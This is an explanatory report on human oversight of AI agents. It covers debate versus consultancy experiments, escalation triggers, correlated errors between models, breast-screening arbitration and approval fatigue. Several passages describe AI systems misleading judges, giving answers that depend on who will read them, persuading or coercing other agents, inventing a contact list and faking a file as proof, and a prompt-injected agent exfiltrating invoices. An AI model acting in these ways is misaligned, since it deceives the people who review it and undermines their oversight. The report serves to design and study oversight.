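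They illustrate this by counting prime numbers, but the same method works on a pile of invoices. Suppose one agent says that 1,024 invoices add up to $60,000 and the other disputes the total. The first agent must state a total for each half of the pile, and the opponent picks a half whose total is wrong. After ten rounds of halving, one invoice remains, and the arbitrator can check it.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one agent argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Consultancy resembles the usual sign-off arrangement, in which the signer gets one recommendation. But researchers give the consultant the wrong answer to argue for half the time, and nobody would deploy an agent that was wrong that often.

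### Judges who cannot see the evidence

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The judge saw the question and two possible answers but not the story. The debaters, most of them students from New York University's debate team, had the whole story and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine.

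Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference. The debates were also about a third shorter. Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than debaters, but those who had to defend a wrong answer still fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of the consultant. Genuine quotations therefore do little to protect a judge unless someone can point out what they omit.

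When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% accurate with consultancy. GPT-4 argued poorly for false answers, and judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

A few months later, an experiment with stronger AI debaters found a clear benefit. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read a finished transcript.

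Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the agents were, using AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If this holds for people, a signer who receives a single recommendation will be easier to mislead as agents become more persuasive, and an opposing agent will become more useful.

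Both experiments suit debate unusually well because only the debaters had the evidence and the story contained the answer. An arbitrator, however, can read the exhibits, and they may not settle the dispute.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the story experiments had no prior view of the answer, but signers often have one. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19. The participants judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after hearing from GPT-4o agents that could cite reference sources.

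Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's final lead was 15 points among people with mainstream views and five points among sceptics, though the five-point lead could be due to chance. Among judges who started with the right answer, only 49% still gave it after a consultant had argued against it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent human study, with 507 participants across several procedures. Participants judged statements on ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and then judged the statement it was about. Among the 80 who dealt with a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3%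 to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The two groups started at different levels, and chance could explain the gap between their final scores, so the changes of mind are better evidence. Debate moved 19 people from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 from right to wrong. The consultant corrected 16 people and misled 18.

| Study | Who argued | What people judged | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
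|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | A story they could not read | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | A story they could not read | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | A story they could not read | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Claims about COVID-19 | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claims about science and technology | 57.6% | 48.8% |

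Debate beat consultancy by nine or ten points in four of the five comparisons, which is fairly consistent for such different tasks. But in the last study, people's final judgments were correct only slightly more than half the time, and those who had begun with a false belief about the general subject reached just 44%. No subject experts had verified the statements, so some judgments marked wrong may have been right.

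When Carro and colleagues grouped judges in threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5% from about 59% for individual judges in the same experiments. When people who had read the same debate discussed it, their accuracy didn't change but their confidence rose. An office that wants two or three signers on a hard case should therefore probably collect their votes before they talk.

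### Where the advantage shrinks

Debate helps less when the judge already has the information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on tasks with several kinds of gap between judge and debater. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the results, debate was little better than letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

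Results for the AI judges in the 2026 study were similarly mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. These models probably knew most of the facts beforehand, so a debate added little information and might have confused them. An arbitrator who has read every exhibit may be in a similar position and have less to gain from a debate than one who has read only the summary.

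The debaters also need to know more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped AI judges on code and logic problems only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A post on these experiments, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the rebuttals changed almost nothing. That suggests a simpler design, in which one agent recommends an outcome and another criticises it once. But dropping the reply would be risky with human judges. In the debates that Michael's team ran, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

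An opposing agent may do more to prevent deception than to add insight. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports an image-recognition experiment with AI judges. When a single agent argued unopposed (consultancy), the judge's accuracy fell as the agent became more capable. Under debate, accuracy stayed level but was barely higher than when the judge combined its own guesses from random glimpses of the picture.

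The biggest limitation for a sign-off system is that the studies compare debate with a consultant that is wrong half the time, which makes any alternative look good. The published counts in the COVID-19 study imply that judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates held, judges would do better with a consultant than with a debate once the consultant was right in more than about 70% of cases, and they would do better still by simply following it. The rates would probably change as people learned how reliable the consultant was. But even at the best debate result, where judges were right 88% of the time, a judge would add errors overall if the agents' own recommendation was right 95% of the time.

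Debate is therefore most suitable for cases where the agents' recommendation is little better than a guess. Debate is also slow. The COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes each, so a signer with 60 files a day would need 11 hours to hear a debate on each. A careful office would probably want to give its signers both a debate and a recommendation of known reliability, but none of these experiments showed judges the two together.

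### How a debate can mislead the signer

The agent that argues better may be arguing for the wrong side. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, tried to change people's minds about British policy in text conversations. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

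The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters they had coached. Its effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that doesn't help an arbitrator who has to sign within the week.

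Those conversations were one-sided and concerned opinions, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate. Two equally skilled agents should cancel out much of each other's rhetoric, but one may still argue better than the other in a particular case. When human judges erred in the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, it was most often because the agent with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. The imbalance could be worse if each party to a dispute brought its own agent and one could afford a better model. An office can reduce the imbalance by using the same model for both sides, limiting the length of their arguments, and running a second debate with the sides swapped.

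Some arguments are too long to check. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof of several thousand pages in which the agents dispute one lemma and the judge doesn't know what most of the words mean. If the agents narrow the dispute step by step, they should eventually reach something the judge can check, but the honest agent must be able to work out every intermediate step. The original theory allowed it exponentially many steps, which no real system could perform. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest agent needs only a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly with the size of the problem.

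These are theorems about ideal players. A claim that one contractor delayed another may rest on 20 weak pieces of evidence rather than one decisive piece. Irving and colleagues concede that people find such arguments hard to judge, and suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. They also want an agent to be able to win by showing that the question cannot be settled in the space available.

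If both sides lack the decisive document, the debate cannot supply it. Irving's team compare this to debating whether a coin landed heads when nobody reveals the coin. If neither agent searched the foreman's text messages, both may argue skilfully about the invoices, and the arbitrator will have no reason to suspect that evidence is missing. Two copies of one model that work from the same search are especially likely to miss the same evidence. The experiments with stories did not test this risk, because every debater had the full text.

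Telling signers to do their own research may not be enough. In the experiments in *Confirmation bias*, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Finally, assigning agents to argue both sides can make a settled question look open. One agent in the 2026 study had to argue that supersonic passenger flight never proved viable in the 1970s, although Concorde entered service in 1976. In the COVID-19 study, 13% of the judges who were initially right and highly confident switched to the wrong answer after a debate. Twice as many switched after hearing from a consultant, but neither group would have been misled without hearing the false side.

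The original proposal avoids much of this, because the agents choose their own answers and may agree. A benefits office could likewise instruct an agent to oppose a recommendation only if it finds a real objection, and otherwise to report what it checked. The agent might then concede too readily, particularly if it shares the first agent's blind spots or the two have influenced each other. But a signer would still learn more from an honest concession than from a forced objection.

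### What to show the signer

A signer does not need the full transcript. For the dispute over notice, a useful page might state that both agents agree the subcontractor sent a formal letter on 12 May, after the deadline, but disagree about whether an email of 3 May already counted as notice. It would include each side's quotations from the clause and the email, and note that the contractor's mail log would show whether anyone received the email.

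Software should check each quotation against the source and link it to the surrounding page. Khan's team ran this check and told judges to trust only the quotations that matched. They warn that without verifiable evidence, an agent on the wrong side could invent a story in which it was right. A match proves only that the words are in the document, so the signer also needs to see the sentences before and after the quotation, and the opposing agent needs a chance to quote what the first agent left out.

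When the agents state where they disagree, the arbitrator can spend their limited time on the 3 May email. The arbitrator can also recognise a debate without substance more easily, because an agent that cannot identify which document or inference it disputes probably has no case.

The missing mail log may matter more than either argument. If it is available, the signer should ask for it before deciding which side is more convincing. An arbitrator limited to the parties' submissions would at least know that the award depended on a gap in the evidence.

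Software can also prevent some hasty decisions. A third of the mistaken verdicts in Michael's debates came from judges who stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations. The signer should use that round to open the disputed documents. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a critique as an opportunity to verify rather than as testimony, and a signer who rejects the draft because the critic sounded confident is still relying on a recommendation they haven't checked.

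## Which cases should be escalated when agents disagree, and when they agree?

An office can't hold an 11-minute debate on every file, so it has to choose which files get close attention. One way is to escalate only the cases that meet a set condition, called a trigger. Decisions in the other cases take effect unseen or with only a quick signature, so the choice of trigger limits which errors a signer can catch.

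### What the usual triggers detect and miss

| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between agents | Errors that only some of the agents make | Errors that all of them make |
| Low confidence | Cases where the agent's answer is unstable or close to even odds | Confident mistakes |
| High stakes | Cases where one error would do great harm | Small errors repeated over thousands of cases |
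| Irreversibility | Outcomes that nobody can undo, such as a demolition | Reversible errors that nobody notices in time |
| Unfamiliar case | Cases unlike those used to test the agents | Ordinary-looking cases with one unusual fact |

High stakes and irreversibility mean that an error would do more harm, not that the recommendation is more likely to be wrong. They are easy to write into software, for example as a $50,000 payment limit, but a limit on single payments lets through ten payments of $6,000 to the same contractor. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend letting software handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending high-impact, irreversible, novel or uncertain ones to people.

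Uncertainty is hard to measure. One method is to ask a model the same question many times and see how often the answer repeats. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question. In one set of results on graduate-level science questions, the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. An office that escalated only unstable answers would have missed all of those errors. Most office files are easier than these questions, but an agent's consistency is a poor substitute for a record of how often it has been right.

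An escalation rule can select only cases the agent got wrong and still miss most of its errors. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent investigated 60 possible frauds that a statistical classifier had already scored, and reached the right verdict in 39. The researchers then tested a rule that escalated a case to a person if the agent contradicted a clearly high or clearly low classifier score. The rule selected two cases, and the agent was wrong in both, but its other 19 errors were among the 58 cases decided automatically. The classifier alone would have been right in 43 cases, so dropping the agent would have prevented more errors than escalating those two cases. The researchers designed the rule after seeing these 60 cases, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

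### When a review is worth its cost

The accuracy condition compares the errors a signer corrects with the ones they introduce. To decide whether one case deserves a review, an office also needs to consider the harm each error would do and the cost of the signer's time. Let *q* be the chance that the recommendation in this case is wrong, *d* the catch rate and *f* the wrongful override rate. Let *L* be the harm if a wrong recommendation goes through, *M* the harm if the signer spoils a right one, and *c* the cost of the review. The office should review the case if

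*q* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *q*) × *f* × *M* > *c*

The left side is the expected loss that the review avoids. Disagreement and low confidence are useful triggers because they tend to raise *q*, while high stakes and irreversibility raise *L*. An unfamiliar case also raises *q*, but it may lower *d*, because the signer may never have seen such a case either. An office should therefore send unfamiliar cases to someone who knows the subject, if there is one.

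An office doesn't know these values for a single file, but it can estimate them for groups of files, such as disputed claims or claims above $50,000, by having careful reviewers decide a sample from each group.

### A second agent checks the 10,000 cases

In the earlier example, agents prepared 10,000 cases and got 500 wrong. A signer who hurried through all 10,000 left 445 errors. Suppose a second agent now also decides each case, and signers receive only the cases where the two agents disagree. The second agent disagrees with 300 of the 500 wrong answers and 760 of the right ones, so signers receive 1,060 cases.

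Reviewers have more than nine times as long for each case as they would if they reviewed everything. Suppose this raises their catch rate from 30% to 80%, but also raises their wrongful override rate from 1% to 5%, because every correct answer they see now comes with an objection. The second column below shows the result, and the third shows the result if the agents share 400 errors instead of 200.

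| | Agents share 200 errors | Agents share 400 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 1,060 | 860 |
| Errors in cases that no human saw | 200 | 400 |
| Errors that signers saw and missed | 60 | 20 |
| Right answers that signers made wrong | 38 | 38 |
| Errors remaining | 298 | 458 |

With 200 shared errors, escalation leaves a third fewer errors than hurried review and needs about a tenth as many reviews. With 400, it leaves more errors than hurried review, even though the signers are just as careful. The two approaches leave the same number of errors when there are about 384 shared errors.

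Suppose every wrong outcome costs $1,000 and a review costs $40. In the first version, 28% of the disputed recommendations are wrong, and reviewing one avoids an expected loss of about $190. Only 2.2% of the agreed recommendations are wrong. If signers reviewed 1,000 of those with the same catch and override rates, they would correct about 18 errors and introduce 49 by overriding correct recommendations. Signers would probably override less often when no agent had disagreed, but reviewing every agreed recommendation would still be hard to justify unless a missed error does much more harm than a wrongful override.

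### How often do language models make the same mistake?

The example depends on how often the agents make mistakes on the same cases, known as correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time.

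Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better agents will make fewer mistakes, but if this pattern holds, a second agent will expose a smaller share of those that remain.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked independently and at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job, but the rest would have gained little from applying to another firm with a different model.

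The 60% figure does not settle how many errors would escape a second agent, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. If the only possible outcomes are approval and refusal, two wrong agents always agree. What matters then is how often they are both wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

shared error rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

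Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two agents' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if they err independently. In the first version of the example, the second agent is wrong on 960 cases: the 200 shared errors plus 760 cases where it disputes a right answer. If their errors were independent, the agents would share only 48. Sharing 200 errors corresponds to a correlation of 0.24, and sharing 400 corresponds to 0.49.

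Both are close to what researchers have measured. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between nine models from seven developers that judged whether one sentence follows from another. At that correlation, the agents in the example would share about 320 errors, and about 390 would remain after escalation. That is a modest improvement on 445, though the signers would also have far fewer files to read. A benefits office would have to measure its own correlation, which could be higher or lower.

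Adding agents helps less than it would if they were independent. If *k* models have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, or 2.2 votes for the nine models. Kohli found that the models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and that these verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than majority verdicts overall, which were right on only 72% of all items. The reference answers were the majority views of 100 people, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

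Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so neither a vote among them nor software that picks the best model for each problem could get more than 94.8% right. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the problems, so testing agents two at a time can make a large panel look safer than it is.

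This ceiling doesn't apply to a human, who can give an answer that no model gave, but the case has to reach the human first. If all the agents are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so no disagreement reveals the error. On an open question, such as how much to award, they may name different sums, which shows that something is wrong.

### Agents that change one another's answers

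Agents that start with different views may lose them in discussion. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents roles, such as senior academic and junior researcher, and had them discuss decisions such as whether to submit a manuscript. The researchers did not instruct the agents to agree. At each turn, an agent gave one answer for its partner to read and another that it was told would stay confidential.

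The two answers normally conflicted about 3% of the time. When one agent had something to gain from agreeing with its partner, such as support for a future grant, its answers conflicted about 40% of the time. The rate was 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and above 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues point out that the confidential answer is not necessarily what the agent "really" concluded. But if an agent's answer depends on who will read it, its agreement is weak evidence about the case. Smith, Guo and colleagues found in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) that agents instructed to persuade, deceive or coerce could also get reviewing agents to approve requests they would otherwise have rejected.

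An agent can mislead others without trying to. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using different models did not protect the agents once they shared a false source.

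### Getting more out of agreement

The simplest precaution is to record each agent's answer before it sees the other agents' answers. Reid and colleagues recommend this, along with varying the order in which agents contribute. The office should base escalation on these first answers, so that an initial disagreement still counts even if the agents later settle on one answer. It should also avoid telling a checking agent that the draft comes from a superior, since rank gave the agents in the experiment a reason to conform.

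The second agent should also gather its own evidence, since a shared search leaves both with the same gaps. In the excavation claim, if one agent starts from the site diary and the other from the accounts, one may find what the other missed.

The evidence for the common advice to use models from different companies is weaker. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 models judge whether claims were true, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The overlap also depends on how often each model is wrong, so replacing one model with a less similar but less accurate one may not help. An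 office should therefore test candidate pairs on past cases with known answers, and choose the pair that shares the fewest errors without disputing too many right answers.

The office can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking each agent, in separate questions, whether the subcontractor's notice was on time and whether it was late. An agent that says yes to both is wrong about one of them. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept 10 of 100 false claims. They also both accept the opposite of six of these claims, so the check exposes those six errors but misses the other four, where both models are consistently wrong. A detector trained to find shared errors ranked them above correct agreements about 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claim, but only 64–66% of the time on unfamiliar ones.

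*DFAH-Bench* (2026), a study of financial agents, proposes reviewing how agents reached a unanimous decision as well as the decision itself. If repeated runs approve the same loan after consulting different records, a person could check whether the difference is harmless or a required step is missing. Nobody has tested whether this is worth the reviewers' time.

None of these checks replaces a random sample of the agreed cases. A sample of 500 of the 8,940 agreed cases would contain about 11 errors in the first version of the example and about 22 in the second. Correcting them would hardly change the total number of errors, but the sample lets the office estimate how many errors its trigger misses. If reviewers found 11 errors, the office could conclude that roughly 100 to 350 of the agreed cases were wrong.

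The sample would increase the signers' workload of 1,060 cases by nearly half, so the office might run it at full size only when it introduces a new agent or changes a model. The reviewers should decide each case before they see the agents' answer. Otherwise they may accept the agents' errors, and the sample will make the agents look more accurate than they are.

### How breast screening handles disagreement

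Breast screening has long escalated cases when the two readers of a mammogram disagree. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* explains that the second reader may look at the first one's opinion. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, one or more radiologists decide, which is called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. If both readers clear the mammogram, there is no arbitration.

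MASAI used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each image. Researchers in Britain have instead tested AI as a replacement for the second reader. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, applied a Google system to old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that met each centre's rule. The researchers already knew which women had developed cancer in the 39 months after their mammograms.

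| When the cancer came to light | Two human readers: flagged | Kept after arbitration | Human and AI: flagged | Kept after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

A human paired with AI flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as two humans had, but arbitration removed most of the advantage. The arbiters overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. The final detection rates were 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that chance could explain. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of the same AI system, had simulated replacing the second reader and estimated a 17.7% rise in detection.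 The two studies used different women, but the contrast is a good reason to test escalation with the people who will settle the cases.

It would be unfair to attribute all 93 cases to bias against the AI. The arbiters also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, so about 96% of the recalls they rejected concerned women without cancer. Experts had marked the tumour's location in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those, the AI had pointed to the wrong place, so it had recalled the right woman for a reason the arbiters could see was mistaken. In another 24, it had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else. The arbiters could often check earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, and may have been reassured when they saw no change. They also had no confidence score for the AI's marks.

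Of the 723 cancers in the study, the human reader and the AI had both cleared about 250, while arbitration dismissed only about 117 that at least one of them had flagged. Many of the 250 were probably not yet visible, so a third reader might not have found them, but the procedure did not send those cases to one.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, examines arbitration during actual screening. Radiologists discussed every mammogram that a colleague or the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that the radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone and 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist alone had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI alone.

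The radiologists were probably too quick to dismiss the AI, but the gap between 3.4% and 22% exaggerates their mistake. If they recalled only the most alarming of the AI's cases, they would find cancer in a larger share of them. A fairer comparison counts every flagged woman, recalled or not. By that measure, about 1% of the AI's flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.5% of the single radiologists' flags, even though the radiologists followed up the AI's flags a third as often.

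In Germany's mammography screening programme, the value of a review depended heavily on what triggered it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that an AI alert prompted radiologists to reconsider 2,233 examinations. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 women turned out to have cancer, or about one for every 11 alerts. Radiologists also discussed 8,032 examinations that had worried a human reader but that the AI had classed as normal, and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 400. If the programme had to cut back on reviews, it would miss far fewer cancers by cutting these discussions than by cutting the reviews prompted by AI alerts.

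Disagreement also creates work. In the London study, arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every recall. Total reading time still fell, by 36% and 44% respectively, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Arbitrations can increase more because the readers are poorly matched than because many cases are hard. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, human readers disagreed with each other about blocked retinal veins in at most 0.3% of images, while a human and the AI disagreed in 7.3%.

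### Approval fatigue

Every added trigger sends signers more cases, which can lead to approval fatigue, where people scrutinize requests less as they are asked to approve more of them. Reid and colleagues warn that review can become automatic long before any failure reveals the problem. This could happen to a programmer within an hour if a coding agent asks permission for each command, since nearly all of the commands will be harmless.

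Fatigue can cancel the benefit of a broader trigger. Suppose the office in the example adds conditions until signers receive 4,000 cases, which contain 400 of the 500 errors. If the extra load cuts their catch rate to 40% and they wrongly change 3% of the right answers, they miss 240 errors and introduce 108. Adding the 100 errors they never see leaves 448 in total. With the narrower trigger, signers saw only 300 of the original errors, but the total left was 298.

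Reid and colleagues therefore propose a limit on how many cases each reviewer handles in a given period. When the queue exceeds the limit, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This is sensible, but it works only if managers accept the delay. Otherwise they will be tempted to raise the limit whenever work piles up, which is when reviewers are most tired.

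Another approach is to ask a person to approve a consequence instead of a single step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A malicious instruction hidden in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

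The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
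| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Volunteers took about twice as long over the final version as over the short description, so an organisation that halved its requests could use the final version without increasing total review time.

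The experiment lasted about 20 minutes and did not test fatigue. Unsafe requests would also be much rarer in ordinary work than the experiment's one in two, which makes them easier to miss. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software that identifies the consequences, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If an organisation asked for approval only when this software flagged a problem, about one violation in nine would go through without anyone seeing it.

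## What makes a signer check the case before approving it?

Even when an escalation rule sends the right case to a signer, the signer may approve it without opening the evidence. Researchers have tried to prevent this by making people give their own answer first, warning them about errors, and giving them cues or explanations. Several of these remedies worked in one experiment but failed in another.

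### Answering before seeing the recommendation

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick, intuitive judgment at the moment of decision and makes a person think. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. An arbitrator could read the exhibits, write down a provisional award of $40,000, and only then open the agents' draft. If the draft awards $60,000, the arbitrator has a reason to find out why the two amounts differ.

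*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrate. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

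| What participants had | Found the main source when the AI was wrong | Found it across all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| One of the three forcing methods | 27% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, the drop was only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. The experiment found no detectable difference between the three forcing methods, so it provides no evidence that answering first works better than a simple delay.

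Overall accuracy hardly changed, even though people caught more errors. Judging from the averages, participants in the forcing groups were right on about 67% of the questions where the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion at once. If that difference is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy when the AI was wrong in fewer than about a fifth of cases, because the additional correct answers people overrode would outnumber the additional errors they caught.

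Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An office that chose its review screen based on signers' preferences might therefore pick the one with which they catch the fewest errors. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from forcing than those who don't.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered alone first scored slightly lower in the end than those who consulted the AI first.

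### A heart-sound AI that grew steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested forcing with an AI that gradually broke down in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians.

Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but then edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

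Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Participants' accuracy after seeing the AI's advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI. In later blocks they did better than the AI, so they rejected some of its mistakes, but they did worse than they would have unaided. Some participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and these first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout. This shows that the recordings had not become harder and that participants gave up correct answers after seeing the advice.

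Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is also the share of wrong recommendations that people caught. It was 65% among those who saw the recommendation first and 52% among those who answered first, compared with 50% for guessing. With 24 people in each group, chance could explain the gap, but the trial offers no evidence that making people answer first protected them from wrong recommendations.

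The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, but only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline afterwards without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 of the 48 said it had become less reliable.

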